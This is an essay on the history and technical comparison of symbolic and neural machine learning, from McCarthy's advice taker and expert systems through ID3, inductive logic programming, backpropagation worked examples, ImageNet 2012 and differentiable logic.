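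Stating facts also had practical advantages over giving commands. The program could combine a new fact with those it already had. The order of the facts would matter less, so a teacher could add forgotten ones later. The teacher would also need to know little about the program's current state. McCarthy acknowledged that a procedure written as commands runs faster.

His argument is good evidence that a learner needs a suitable representation, but it doesn't show that people must be able to read or write it. His own counterexample was genes, where small changes produce many useful changes in animals, though he admitted that it was very hard to see how. He also considered only learners that try out whole behaviors, whereas gradient descent uses the error to calculate how to change each weight.

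### Simon's question

In his 1983 paper "Why Should Machines Learn?", Herbert Simon gave a different reason for writing knowledge by hand. People take years to learn a skill, and each person has to start from the beginning, whereas a program's knowledge can be copied in moments. Simon asked why anyone would make computers learn so slowly when a programmer could put the knowledge in directly.

Scott (1983), in *Learning*, replied that this assumes programming is easier than teaching. Building an expert system took great effort from at least two people, a specialist and a programmer. Students can learn a good deal even from a poor teacher because they organize most of the subject themselves. They also learn things from practice that the teacher could not have stated. Otherwise, Scott wrote, programming a computer to write programs would be as easy as teaching an introductory programming course.

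Scott also pointed out that copying and learning work well together. One machine can learn slowly, and its owner can then make a thousand copies of it. Developers of large neural networks do this today.

Simon had made an exception, accepting that learning would be necessary for a system so complex that nobody could modify it directly, even knowing what knowledge it lacked. A neural network with billions of weights fits this description. Simon's paper also called for more research on how people learn, why it takes them so long and how they make discoveries.

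Whether a program that accepts advice has learned depends on the definition of learning. Simon defined it as a change that lets a system do better when it repeats a task or attempts a similar one. By that definition, the advice taker would learn whenever a new fact improved its performance. Scott objected that putting a new blade in a razor would then count as learning. He defined learning as "the organization of experience", which excludes facts that a designer supplies. Vityaev and Mantsivoda's complaint is about learning in Scott's sense, since they want systems that adjust to feedback from a changing world.

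### Getting rules out of experts

Writing knowledge by hand took the builders of expert systems a lot of work. Usually, a programmer interviewed a specialist and turned the answers into rules. In 1977, Edward Feigenbaum, who led much of the early work at Stanford, called this step the bottleneck of applied AI.

Donald Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, explained why it was so hard to get rules from experts. Specialists in chemistry, medicine and equipment repair were confident they could state the rules they followed. Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh tested this and concluded that the more complex a skill is, the smaller the share of it an expert can put into words. He gave no figures for these tests, but he thought experts reached this limit "surprisingly soon". After nearly ten years of such work, he wrote, no more than about ten expert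 systems were earning money.

Michie noted that experts usually train apprentices by choosing a series of examples and letting them work out the rest, rather than by reciting rules. He wanted programs to learn the same way. He had a stake in this view because his laboratory had developed a learning program that was on sale for personal computers. But Bobrow and Stefik had also found that experts could not supply all the necessary knowledge in advance.

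Some projects overcame the bottleneck. MYCIN's builders got enough rules from physicians for the program to match specialists on meningitis, a narrow subject with a settled vocabulary. But even successful builders had to keep their rules up to date.

### The upkeep of XCON

XCON was one of the most successful commercial expert systems. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation began using it around 1980 to check customers' orders and work out how the cabinets, cables and circuit boards should fit together. The work could take people up to 90 days, and XCON reduced it to about 90 minutes.

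Digital kept introducing new products, and each one could require new rules or changes to old ones. XCON had fewer than 1,000 rules at first and about 6,200 by 1987, when its maintainers reported that roughly half of them changed every year, which works out to about 12 per working day. A changed rule could affect when other rules applied, so the maintainers had to understand how the rules interacted. Digital developed a more structured language, RIME, to make this easier.

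XCON still saved Digital far more than it cost, and learning from examples might not have helped much with its main problem. When Digital introduced a new circuit board, there were no past orders for it to learn from, but the engineers knew exactly which slots the board would fit, so it made sense to write the rules by hand. Hand-written rules are a worse choice when nobody can state the knowledge so exactly, as with common sense.

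### Cyc

Cyc was the most ambitious attempt to write down common sense. Douglas Lenat started the project in Austin, Texas, in 1984. He and his colleagues set out to express in a logical language the everyday facts that reference books leave out because every reader knows them, such as the fact that a person can't be in two places at once.

Lenat and Feigenbaum's plan included learning and had three stages. First, people would enter a large body of knowledge by hand. This knowledge would then allow the program to learn by reading, with people helping when it got stuck. Finally, the program would make discoveries of its own. This is McCarthy's order of work on a much larger scale. Lenat expected reading to take over from hand entry in the mid-1990s.

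That never happened on the scale he had planned. People were still writing knowledge for Cyc when Lenat died in 2023. In a 2025 history of the project, Yuxi Liu put the total at about 30 million statements, 2,000 person-years of work and $200 million. By comparison, Turing's sixty programmers would have needed 3,000 person-years.

Cyc's builders also had to find practical answers to problems that critics of logic had raised. They divided its knowledge into thousands of contexts, each meant to be internally consistent, so that two contexts could contradict each other without harm. Hewitt had recommended something similar. General theorem proving was too slow, so the builders added more than a thousand specialized inference programs for particular kinds of question.

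The project produced working applications. At the Cleveland Clinic, for instance, Cyc helped medical researchers turn English questions into precise searches of patient records. But it did not become the general foundation for AI that Lenat had promised. Outsiders have found its abilities hard to measure because most of its contents are proprietary and its developers published few results on standard tests.

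Cyc is evidence against the hope that a program will begin to learn easily once people have told it enough. It is only one project, and a better design might have done more with the same facts, but nobody has tried this approach for longer or spent more money on it.

### Arches and version spaces

Symbolic learning programs existed long before Cyc. According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, Arthur Samuel had been improving his checkers program by hand when he began to wonder whether the machine could make the improvements itself. Samuel's 1959 paper on the program introduced the phrase "machine learning". Scott notes that practice against weak players made the program worse at beating strong ones.

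In 1970 Patrick Winston of MIT completed a program that learned concepts from scenes made of toy blocks. To teach it what an arch is, he showed it two upright blocks supporting a third. He then showed it near misses, examples that fail to be an arch in just one respect. If the two uprights touched, the program added the rule that they must not touch. If the third block lay on the ground, it added the rule that the uprights must support it. The program could therefore learn a rule from one well-chosen example, but it depended on a teacher who already knew the concept and on relations Winston had supplied, such as "supports" and "touches".

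Tom Mitchell's version-space method, from the late 1970s, needs less help from a teacher. The program keeps track of every hypothesis that fits the examples so far. Suppose it is learning which plants have a certain disease, and each example records only whether the season was wet or dry and whether the leaves have spots. A hypothesis can require wet weather, require dry weather or allow either, and it can treat spots in the same three ways, so there are nine hypotheses.

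| Example | Hypotheses that still fit |
|---|---|
| Diseased plant: wet season, spots | "wet and spots", "wet", "spots", "any plant" |
| Healthy plant: dry season, spots | "wet and spots", "wet" |
| Diseased plant: wet season, no spots | "wet" |

After three examples, the program has found the only hypothesis that fits. With more properties, the list of hypotheses would be very long, so Mitchell's program stored only the most general and the most specific ones that fit, which determine all the others. He and his colleagues used the method in a program called LEX, which learned rules of thumb for solving calculus problems.

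One wrong label can ruin the result. If someone records the third plant as healthy, the program discards "wet" and keeps "wet and spots". The next diseased plant without spots then eliminates the last hypothesis. Real data nearly always contain such errors, which researchers call noise.

### How ID3 chooses a question

Ross Quinlan developed ID3 from an exercise that Michie set his class at Stanford in 1978, and it became the best-known symbolic learner. As a student, Quinlan had worked with the psychologist Earl Hunt, whose team published an earlier version of the method in 1966. Michie thought AI researchers had overlooked that version because Hunt published "in the wrong subculture".

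ID3 learns a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer leads either to another question or to a conclusion. It chooses the question that most reduces its uncertainty about the answer. If a fraction p of the examples in a group belong to one class and the rest to another, the uncertainty, in bits, is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This is 1 when the group is evenly divided and 0 when all its members belong to the same class.

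Suppose four of eight plants have brown spot and four have another disease, so the uncertainty is 1. The program can check either the weather or the leaves for yellow halos.

| Question | Answer | Brown spot | Other disease | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the season wet? | yes | 4 | 2 | 0.918 |
| Was the season wet? | no | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Are there yellow halos? | yes | 3 | 1 | 0.811 |
| Are there yellow halos? | no | 1 | 3 | 0.811 |

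Six of the eight plants had a wet season, so the average uncertainty after the question about weather is 6/8 × 0.918, or 0.689. The information gain, which is the reduction in uncertainty, is 0.311. The question about halos leaves an uncertainty of 0.811, so its gain is 0.189. Someone guessing the more common disease in each group would be right about six plants with either question. ID3 chooses the weather question because it identifies the disease in both dry-season plants. It then chooses the best question for the other six.

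For large collections of examples, ID3 builds a tree from a small sample and looks for exceptions to it among the remaining examples. It adds some of these exceptions to the sample and builds a new tree from scratch. In a hard case, it may repeat this about 20 times. This straightforward use of feedback counts against Vityaev and Mantsivoda's complaint.

Quinlan tested ID3 on a chess endgame in which one side has a king and rook and the other a king and knight. The task was to recognize positions where the side with the rook can make a move that guarantees it will capture the knight or give checkmate on its next move. Chess masters sometimes took half a minute over such a position and occasionally got it wrong. From 715 examples, ID3 produced a tree in 34 seconds. The best program Quinlan could write by hand took him months, was no more accurate than the tree, and ran at a fifth of the speed.

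The 34 seconds do not include most of the human work. ID3 received each position as a list of 49 properties that people had devised, and choosing useful properties was a hard part of the problem.

The tree was also impossible for a chess master to understand, although each of its questions was readable. So symbolic representation alone does not make a program's knowledge intelligible. Michie's remedy was to break a problem into smaller ones and learn a simple rule for each. Developers used this approach to build WILLARD, which forecast severe thunderstorms with 30 small sets of rules, and they needed about 140 examples out of nine million possible situations.

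### The soybean experiment

In a study published in 1980, Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky of the University of Illinois compared two sets of rules for diagnosing soybean diseases. They wrote one set from a plant pathologist's account of how he made diagnoses, and a program called AQ11 learned the other from diagnosed cases. The learned rules did better on a few hundred test cases. A journal reprinted the study in 1999 as *Knowledge acquisition by encoding expert rules versus computer induction from examples*.

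The figures differ between accounts. Michie describes a 1976 version of the study with 19 diseases. *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois* (1983), by Michalski, Davis and colleagues, describes a later system with 17. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the first diagnosis was correct.

| Account | Test cases | Expert's rules | Learned rules |
|---|---|---|---|
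| Michie, on the 1976 version | 376 | 83 | over 99 |
| Michalski and colleagues | 340 | 71.8 | 97.6 |

In the 1976 version, the pathologist, Barry Jacobsen, improved his rules, raising their score to 93 percent. According to Michie, he then adopted the learned rules as his reference material.

Most of the gap in the later version came from ranking. The system could suggest several diseases when their scores were close, and both sets of rules usually produced two or three suggestions. The suggestions included the correct disease in 96.9 percent of cases with the expert's rules and 100 percent with the learned ones, but the expert's rules were much worse at putting it first.

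A rule learned from examples can also be right for odd reasons. The expert's description of purple seed stain mentions purple seeds that appear in September or October. The learned rule has two alternative sets of conditions, one of which includes purple seeds, while the other requires only normal leaves and abnormal seeds of normal size. The second set may be enough to distinguish purple seed stain from the other 16 diseases in the study, but the rule would probably misdiagnose a new disease that affected only the seeds.

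Mistakes in writing down the rules may also have hurt the expert's score. Marion Edwards tried to reproduce the results in 1991 with a public version of the soybean data, but could not. In a note that Bloedorn (1992) passed on in *Soybean data explanation*, she reported that the public data differed from the original and contained contradictions. For example, it described the stems of 144 plants as both normal and fallen over, probably because someone had swapped the codes for "yes" and "no". She also reported that the expert's rule for one root disease called for below-normal rainfall, although all ten cases in the public data had above-normal rainfall.

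Edwards could not always tell whether such a conflict came from the rules or from the data. Correcting the contradictions in the data hardly affected her overall results. On average, the expert's rules included the correct disease among their suggestions 82.9 percent of the time before the corrections and 83 percent afterward.

These problems make the exact size of the advantage uncertain. The experiment is still good evidence that a symbolic program could learn better rules than an expert could state, more than thirty years before neural networks became dominant. But the program depended heavily on people. Michalski and colleagues chose 41 properties that a grower could check without a microscope. They also chose the possible values of each property, distinguishing between values only where the difference might affect the diagnosis. A person then had to look at the plant and enter the answers.

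### Learning rules with variables

ID3 describes each example by a fixed list of properties, which makes relations between things awkward to represent. Inductive logic programming, a field that Stephen Muggleton named in 1991, learns rules in first-order logic. A program receives background knowledge, examples for which the target predicate is true, and examples for which it is false. Given facts about who is whose parent and a few examples of grandparents, it can learn

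parent(x, y), parent(y, z) → grandparent(x, z)

The rule applies to any family, including families that were not in the program's examples. The program also accepts background knowledge in the same language as the rules it learns, so it comes close to the learner McCarthy wanted, one that people can also tell things.

Learning logical rules is difficult because there are so many possible rules. With ten two-place predicates and three variables, there are 10 × 3 × 3, or 90, possible conditions. These can be combined into 117,480 rules with three conditions and more than 2.5 million with four. A program that needs two rules of three conditions each has nearly seven billion pairs to consider. Changing one condition can make a nearly correct rule useless, so the program can't always reach the right answer through small improvements.

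Much of the progress in this field has come from ruling out many candidate rules at once. In 2021 Andrew Cropper and Rolf Morel published Popper, a system that learns from its failures. If a rule covers something it shouldn't, Popper also discards every more general version of it. If a rule misses an example it should cover, Popper discards the more specific versions. In 2025 Cropper, David Cerna and Matti Järvisalo added a way to avoid testing rules that differ only in how their variables are named. On problems that included visual reasoning and game playing, this could cut the time needed from over an hour to 17 seconds.

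Researchers also reduced symbolic learners' sensitivity to noise, which was a serious defect of the early methods but not inherent to symbolic learning. Later decision-tree programs removed branches that only a few examples supported, and some inductive logic programs now allow a few errors to get a shorter set of rules.

Background knowledge can help neural networks learn too. Belle describes experiments in which researchers penalized a network during training whenever its answers violated a logical constraint. The network then needed far fewer examples than one that had to learn the constraint from the data. McCarthy's belief that telling a program things can make learning easier was right in at least some cases, though not in the way he expected.

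### Where the concepts came from

It is fair to call learning marginal in mainstream symbolic AI for a decade or so. Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, lists "performance versus learning" as an issue that separated AI from pattern recognition between 1955 and 1965, and dates the issue's return to about 1975. He warned that his dates were rough and that he had taken sides in some of the disputes. Scott similarly wrote that AI had until recently concentrated on intelligent performance and left the ability to acquire it to the programs' designers.

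That neglect cannot explain the whole outcome. By the mid-1980s, learning from examples was an active field with commercial products, and its methods kept improving. Yet decades of further work did not produce symbolic learning programs that could recognize faces or follow conversations.

All these programs started from a vocabulary that people had chosen. Winston supplied "supports", the soybean researchers "yellow halos", and Quinlan his 49 properties of chess positions. Michie wrote that he knew of no source for such properties except the specialist. The *Review of Machine Learning* makes the same criticism of BACON, a program that rediscovered scientific laws such as Ohm's law. BACON looked for patterns in measurements but did not address the harder problem of deciding what to measure.

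Inductive logic programs can partly overcome this limit by inventing predicates. For example, a program that has to learn "great-grandparent" from only "mother" and "father" needs eight rules, one for each combination of mothers and fathers over three generations. If it invents a predicate that is true of both mothers and fathers, it needs only three rules, two to define the new predicate and one to apply it three times. In 1988, Muggleton and Wray Buntine built a program that invented predicates by running resolution backward.

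The new predicate, which people would call "parent", adds to the program's vocabulary, but the program defines it in terms of "mother" and "father", and somebody had to enter who was whose mother. Defining "yellow halo" in terms of the brightness and color of millions of points in a photograph is much harder, and searching through combinations of conditions helps little.

The most defensible version of the third explanation is therefore that symbolic programs could learn rules but not the basic vocabulary that connects those rules to pictures, sounds and ordinary language. This fits the record better than a general failure to learn. Symbolic programs did well with chess positions, computer parts and questionnaires about soybeans, where a usable vocabulary already existed or specialists could supply one. For photographs and speech, the hand-written vocabulary was usually too crude. Neural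 networks had to learn better features from the raw data to gain an advantage on such tasks, and for decades they could not do this well enough either.

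## How neural networks learn, and why graded values matter

A program that learns its own features has to work out what its intermediate steps should represent from examples that contain only inputs and right answers. Neural networks do this by gradient descent, which works only if a small change to a weight makes a small change to the error. Two-valued outputs don't behave that way, which connects the second explanation, about rigid truth values, to the third, about learning.

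### Training one unit on "or"

Consider a unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, that should output 1 if at least one of them is 1. It first computes a total:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

The inputs are x₁ and x₂, the weights are w₁ and w₂, and b is a bias, a number that the unit adds whatever its inputs are. A threshold unit then outputs 1 if z is above zero and 0 otherwise. A smooth unit instead outputs

y = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

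which rises gradually from nearly 0 to nearly 1 as z increases. The table compares the two when the weights start at 0.5 and −0.5 and the bias at −0.2.

| x₁ | x₂ | Target | z | Threshold output | Smooth output | Smooth output after one training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.7 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.65 |

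The threshold unit gets the last two cases wrong. A common measure of error is half the sum of the squared differences between outputs and targets, which is 1 here. Raising w₂ from −0.5 to −0.49 brings both totals closer to zero, but neither output changes, so the error is still 1. The error drops to 0.5 when w₂ passes −0.3 and to zero when w₂ passes 0.2. Away from these jumps, the error's slope with respect to w₂ is zero, so it doesn't show that w₂ should go up.

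For the smooth unit, the same measure of error starts at 0.566, and raising w₂ by 0.01 lowers it by about 0.003. The slope for w₂ is the sum, over the four examples, of

(y − target) × y(1 − y) × x₂

This comes to −0.28. The slope is −0.24 for w₁ and −0.28 for the bias. Gradient descent subtracts a multiple of each slope from the corresponding weight or bias. With a multiple of 1, the weights become 0.74 and −0.22 and the bias 0.08, and the error falls to 0.387. The output for two zeros gets worse because the other three examples outweigh it, but later steps correct this. Two weights of 6 and a bias of −3, for example, give outputs of about 0.05, 0.95, 0.95 and 1.

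A single threshold unit, such as Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron from the late 1950s, can still learn by a method that doesn't use the slope. If the unit outputs 0 when it should output 1, the perceptron rule adds a fixed amount to the bias and to the weight of every input that is 1. It subtracts the same amount for the opposite mistake. Starting from the same weights, the unit can learn "or" in four corrections of 0.5. The rule always finds weights that solve the problem if any exist, so two-valued outputs alone did not prevent learning.

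### Hidden units and backpropagation

No single threshold unit can learn "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one input is 1. The weights would have to satisfy four conditions:

b ≤ 0
w₁ + b > 0
w₂ + b > 0
w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Since b is not positive, w₁ + w₂ + b is also above zero, which contradicts the fourth condition.

In *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (1985), Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams show a solution with one hidden unit, meaning a unit between the inputs and the output. It turns on only when both inputs are 1, and its weight of −2 then cancels their effect on the output. They also point out that the hidden unit would be unnecessary if the data included a third input for "both are 1". Either somebody supplies that feature, as the soybean researchers supplied "yellow halos", or the network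 has to learn it.

The perceptron rule can't train a hidden unit because it needs a target for each unit it trains, and the examples give targets only for the output. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert analyzed this limitation in 1969. The 1985 report says there was still no equally powerful rule for networks with hidden units, and proposes backpropagation as one. David Parker and Yann LeCun independently developed similar methods.

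Backpropagation calculates how the error would change if each unit's total rose slightly. This number is the unit's error signal. For smooth units, the signals are:

output unit: (y − target) × y(1 − y)
hidden unit: y(1 − y) × sum of (weight to a later unit × that unit's signal)

Suppose an output unit gives 0.7 when it should give 0. Its signal is 0.7 × 0.21, or 0.147. A hidden unit with an output of 0.6 connects to it by a weight of −2, so the hidden unit's signal is 0.24 × (−2) × 0.147, or about −0.07. The negative sign means that a higher total in the hidden unit would reduce the error, so the program can adjust this unit even though nobody specified a target for it. The slope for any weight is the output of the unit it comes from times the signal of the unit it leads to.

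The program repeats this layer by layer, from the output back to the input. One backward pass finds the slope for every weight and takes about as much computation as a forward pass, whereas testing the weights one at a time would take a separate run for each. This largely answers McCarthy's worry that useful changes to a network are too rare to find, since the program calculates a change instead of trying random ones.

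Threshold units would replace the factor y(1 − y) with a slope that is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is infinite. Every signal would then be zero, and the hidden units would learn nothing. This method of learning features therefore requires graded values, although the final answer can still be a plain yes or no.

Gradient descent could also get stuck at weights that no small change improves, even when much better weights exist elsewhere. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams report in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (*Nature*, 1986) that this rarely caused serious trouble. It happened only in networks with barely enough connections for the task, and adding a few more usually gave gradient descent a path around such points.

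### Features that nobody supplied

One of their networks learned to detect whether a row of six zeros and ones is symmetrical. It needed only two hidden units. The weights of one were roughly in the proportions

4, −1, 2, −2, 1, −4

For the symmetrical row 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, the total is 4 + 2 − 2 − 4, or zero. Changing the last digit to 0 makes it 4. Only symmetrical rows give zero, because their opposite weights cancel. The second hidden unit had the same weights with the signs reversed, so one of the two turned on for every asymmetrical row. The network found this solution after going through the 64 possible rows 1,425 times.

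Another network learned two family trees, one English and one Italian, with the same structure. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "aunt", it had to name the relative. It had a separate input for each of the 24 people, so the input didn't show which people shared a nationality or generation. After Rumelhart and colleagues trained it on 100 of the 104 facts, it answered the other four correctly.

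The network passed the information about people through six hidden units. One came to distinguish English people from Italians, another encoded a person's generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. Most of the other units did not encode nationality, so what the network learned about one family helped it with the other. Symbolic programs could also invent predicates, as Muggleton and Buntine's did, but this network's useful features emerged from many small changes to its weights.

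Four test questions are too few to measure how well the method generalizes. People had also already reduced the families to a tidy list of names and relationships. The experiment shows that a network can learn features, but not that those features were better than the ones a specialist would choose.

### ID3 against neural networks

If learning alone explained the success of neural networks, they should have had an advantage only over symbolic programs that didn't learn. Early comparisons with ID3, a symbolic program that learns decision trees, test this directly. Mooney, Shavlik and colleagues (1989) found in *An Experimental Comparison of Symbolic and Connectionist Learning Algorithms* that ID3, the perceptron and backpropagation were about equally accurate on new examples, but backpropagation was much slower.

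Shavlik, Mooney and Towell (1991), in *Symbolic and Neural Learning Algorithms*, replaced those results with a larger study. For every task except the full text-to-speech one, they averaged the results over ten random splits of the data, training on two thirds of the examples and testing on the rest. The smaller text-to-speech task covers only the letter "a".

| Task | ID3, % correct | Perceptron, % correct | Backpropagation, % correct | ID3, training seconds | Backpropagation, training seconds |
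|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soybean diseases | 89.0 | 92.9 | 94.1 | 161 | 5,260 |
| Chess endgame | 97.0 | 93.9 | 96.3 | 33 | 34,700 |
| Hearing disorders | 75.5 | 73.5 | 77.7 | 66 | 19,000 |
| Heart disease | 71.2 | 60.5 | 80.6 | 69 | 4,060 |
| Text to speech, letter "a" | 63.1 | 57.2 | 66.4 | 378 | 234,000 |
| Text to speech, all letters | 64.8 | 49.2 | 63.0 | 5,410 | 168,000 |

Backpropagation was reliably more accurate than ID3 only on the soybean and heart disease data. Only the heart disease data included numerical measurements, but other studies had conflicting results on whether networks generally did better with numerical data. On average, backpropagation took about 150 times as long to train as ID3. On the chess endgame data, it took almost ten hours to reach the accuracy that ID3 reached in half a minute.

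The perceptron has no hidden units, so it can't learn intermediate features, but it still came within a few percentage points of the other methods on soybeans, chess and hearing disorders. Shavlik and colleagues thought this was probably because people had carefully designed the features to bring out the important differences. Even dropping half of the features at random often had little effect. Backpropagation therefore had little to gain on these tasks from learning its own features.

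They also explain how the methods differ even when both can represent the same function. Suppose a diagnosis requires at least five of ten symptoms. One threshold unit can express this by giving each symptom a weight of 1 and requiring a total above 4.5. A set of ordinary if-then rules needs one rule for each combination of five symptoms, or 252 rules. DNA sequences that start the reading of a gene partly fit this pattern, and in a separate study of them, backpropagation was 92 percent accurate and ID3 was 82 percent accurate.

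Networks handled errors and gaps in the data slightly better overall. A wrong value near the top of a decision tree can send an example down the wrong branch, while a network adds up evidence from all its inputs. On the hearing data, though, ID3 handled errors better.

Dietterich, Hild and Bakiri (1995), in *A Comparison of ID3 and Backpropagation for English Text-to-Speech Mapping*, investigated why the two methods performed differently on the text-to-speech task. They trained both methods on 1,000 words and tested them on another 1,000. Each method produced 26 values describing a letter's sound and stress, which a program then matched to the closest permitted code. ID3 got 65.6 percent of the letters right, and backpropagation got 70.6 percent.

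Rounding the network's outputs to 0 or 1 before looking up the code lowered its score to 67.7 percent. Rounding can change which code is closest. Suppose the only permitted codes are 000 and 111, and the outputs are 0.55, 0.55 and 0.05. Adding up the differences puts these outputs closer to 000, but rounding turns them into 110, which is closer to 111.

A simple change that didn't require a neural network nearly closed the gap between ID3 and backpropagation. Dietterich and colleagues allowed only codes that had occurred in the training words and broke ties in favor of common ones. ID3 then got 70.1 percent of the letters right and backpropagation 71.5 percent. The researchers also tested whether the network did better because all 26 outputs shared the same hidden units. Sharing helped the network learn, but removing it made the network's mistakes less like ID3's, so sharing did not explain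 the difference between the methods.

These studies are strong evidence against the claim that neural networks won simply because they learned. When people prepared the features, a symbolic program could learn about as well as a neural network, and much faster.

### ImageNet in 2012

The ImageNet competition of 2012 gave programs photographs instead of prepared features. Each program made five guesses about which of 1,000 categories a photograph belonged to, and its answer counted as correct if one of them was right. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton won with deep neural networks trained by backpropagation. Averaging the predictions of five networks trained only on the competition's photographs gave an error rate of 16.4 percent. Adding two networks that had trained on a larger collection lowered it to 15.3 percent. The best competing entry's error rate was 26.2 percent.

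| | Largest task in the 1991 study | ImageNet in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 4,259 | about 1.2 million |
| Categories | 115 | 1,000 |
| Input | seven letters, as 189 zeros and ones | a photograph, as about 150,000 brightness values |
| Training time for one network | about 47 hours | five to six days on two graphics processors |

The competing entry also learned from the photographs and was not an old logic program. However, it started from features that people had designed, such as summaries of the directions of edges around a point. The winning networks learned their features from the brightness values. Features in the first layer included detectors for edges at different angles and for patches of color, and later layers combined them. This is much better evidence that learned features matter than the family trees are.

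ID3 would have trouble with such input. It could test whether one point in the photograph is bright, but moving the camera slightly can change the result without changing the category.

The networks relied partly on human knowledge. People labeled the photographs and chose a convolutional design, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image. This design built in the knowledge that an edge looks the same wherever it is. The network also needed far fewer weights than if it had learned a separate edge detector for each position.

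The winning team also changed the shape of the units. The slope of the smooth unit, y(1 − y), is at most 0.25. Along a path through eight such units with connecting weights of 1, the slopes multiply to at most 0.25^8, or about 0.000015, so the early layers learn very slowly. The 2012 networks mostly used units that pass on a positive total unchanged and output zero otherwise. Their slope is 1 for any positive total. In a smaller test, Krizhevsky and his colleagues found that a network with these units reached the same training error six times faster than one with conventional smooth units.

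Graded outputs and backpropagation had been available since the 1980s, so they alone can't explain when the breakthrough came. Large collections of labeled photographs and faster processors made it practical for networks to learn features from images.

### Making logic differentiable

If logic-based AI lacked useful slopes, one remedy is to add them. Belle describes logic tensor networks as a leading example. In these systems, a predicate such as "is a cat" is a neural network that takes a description of an object and outputs a truth value between 0 and 1. A rule such as "every cat is an animal" also gets a truth value, and training changes the weights to raise that value.

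Belle illustrates "and" with the minimum, as in Zadeh's fuzzy logic. The minimum is often a poor choice for training. If A has the truth value a and B has the value b, the slopes are

slope of min(a, b) for a = 1 if a < b, and 0 if a > b
slope of a × b for a = b

If A is 0.4 and B is 0.6, the minimum has a slope of 1 for A and 0 for B, so training raises only A, although B is also far from true. The product has slopes of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, so training raises both.

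Products have a different problem, which is that their slopes can become tiny when a rule covers many objects. If 100 statements each have a value of 0.9, their product is about 0.00003, and so is the slope for each statement. Designers usually avoid this by maximizing the logarithm of the product, which gives each statement a slope of 1/0.9, or about 1.1.

Semantic loss, which Jingyi Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses probabilities instead of degrees of truth. Suppose exactly one of the labels "cat" and "dog" must apply, and a network gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4. If the two are independent, the probability that exactly one applies is

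0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56

The loss, which is the negative logarithm of this number, is about 0.58. It falls to 0.20 if the probabilities change to 0.9 and 0.1. The network can reduce this loss on unlabeled photographs because the calculation doesn't require knowing which animal is present.

DeepProbLog connects neural networks to ProbLog, a probabilistic logic language. In its best-known test, the training data are pairs of handwritten digit images, each pair labeled only with the sum of its digits. If the sum is 1, the first digit is 0 and the second is 1, or the reverse. The program adds the probabilities of these two possibilities and trains the network to increase the total. A person supplies the rule for addition, and the network learns to recognize digits without labels for the individual images.

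These systems show that logic can take part in gradient descent, but their gradients don't always train a network to learn the right thing. In a 2022 study, Emile van Krieken, Erman Acar and Frank van Harmelen found that many standard fuzzy operators were highly unsuitable for training. The operators that worked best together did not satisfy the usual laws of logic.

They found a particular problem with "if". One common formula gives "if A then B" the value 1 − a + ab. Suppose the rule is "if it is a raven, it is black", and a network gives a badly lit raven 0.6 for "raven" and 0.2 for "black". The formula's slope is −0.8 for "raven" and 0.6 for "black", so training lowers the network's confidence that the bird is a raven more strongly than it raises its confidence that the bird is black. Both changes make the rule truer, but the first makes the network less accurate because the bird is a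 raven.

In 2024 van Krieken and colleagues criticized the independence assumption that semantic loss and DeepProbLog usually make. One example is the rule that a traffic light can't be red and green at once. A network that is unsure about a blurred photograph should be able to give each color a probability of 0.5. But if the program treats the two as independent, it calculates a probability of 0.25 that both are lit, which the rule forbids. The network can avoid this only by setting one of the probabilities to zero, so the rule pushes it toward more certainty than the photograph justifies.

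A network can also satisfy a rule by learning the wrong concepts. Suppose it is trained on pairs of handwritten zeros and ones, labeled only by whether the digits match. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 will still get every answer right. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut.

Work on these problems has continued. In 2025 van Krieken and colleagues proposed a system that represents how its uncertain concepts depend on one another. It did well at planning routes from images and at driving tasks with rules. The same year, Tran and colleagues presented the Logical Boltzmann Machine, a network that translates formulas of propositional logic into weights. It assigns each combination of truth values a number called its energy, which is lowest for combinations that satisfy the formulas. On five of seven data sets, it learned better than a symbolic system, a neural system and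 one that combined the two. Neither result comes close to the effect that learned features had on image recognition.

Some of the most successful recent combinations of neural networks and logic leave the logic two-valued. They can do this because learning requires gradual change only in the network. Lean either accepts or rejects a step that AlphaProof suggests, so its output has no useful slope, but the network's probability of suggesting an acceptable step changes gradually with its weights. If the network finds an acceptable step 30 percent of the time, training can raise that to 31 percent. Deveci and colleagues applied the same principle in 2026, using a symbolic program to grade a language model's answers about conflicting arguments. The method gives little guidance if the network almost never succeeds, because there are then few successes to reinforce.

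### Learning in a changing world

Symbolic programs are better than neural networks at keeping individual facts up to date. If a customer moves, someone changes the address in the database, and the program uses the new one immediately, with no other changes to the database. Vityaev and Mantsivoda also charge that classical models could not keep adjusting to a changing world, but they describe a database as a very simple semantic model that one can "train" by assigning new values.

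Updating general rules is harder, and people had to do it by hand in hand-written systems, as XCON's maintainers did. But a symbolic learner could relearn its rules from scratch with the new examples included. ID3's speed was a clear advantage, since it could relearn the chess endgame in half a minute. Shavlik and colleagues noted that researchers had proposed versions of ID3 that learn from one new example at a time. Backpropagation could also learn that way, but in their experiments Shavlik and colleagues retrained both methods from scratch whenever they added examples.

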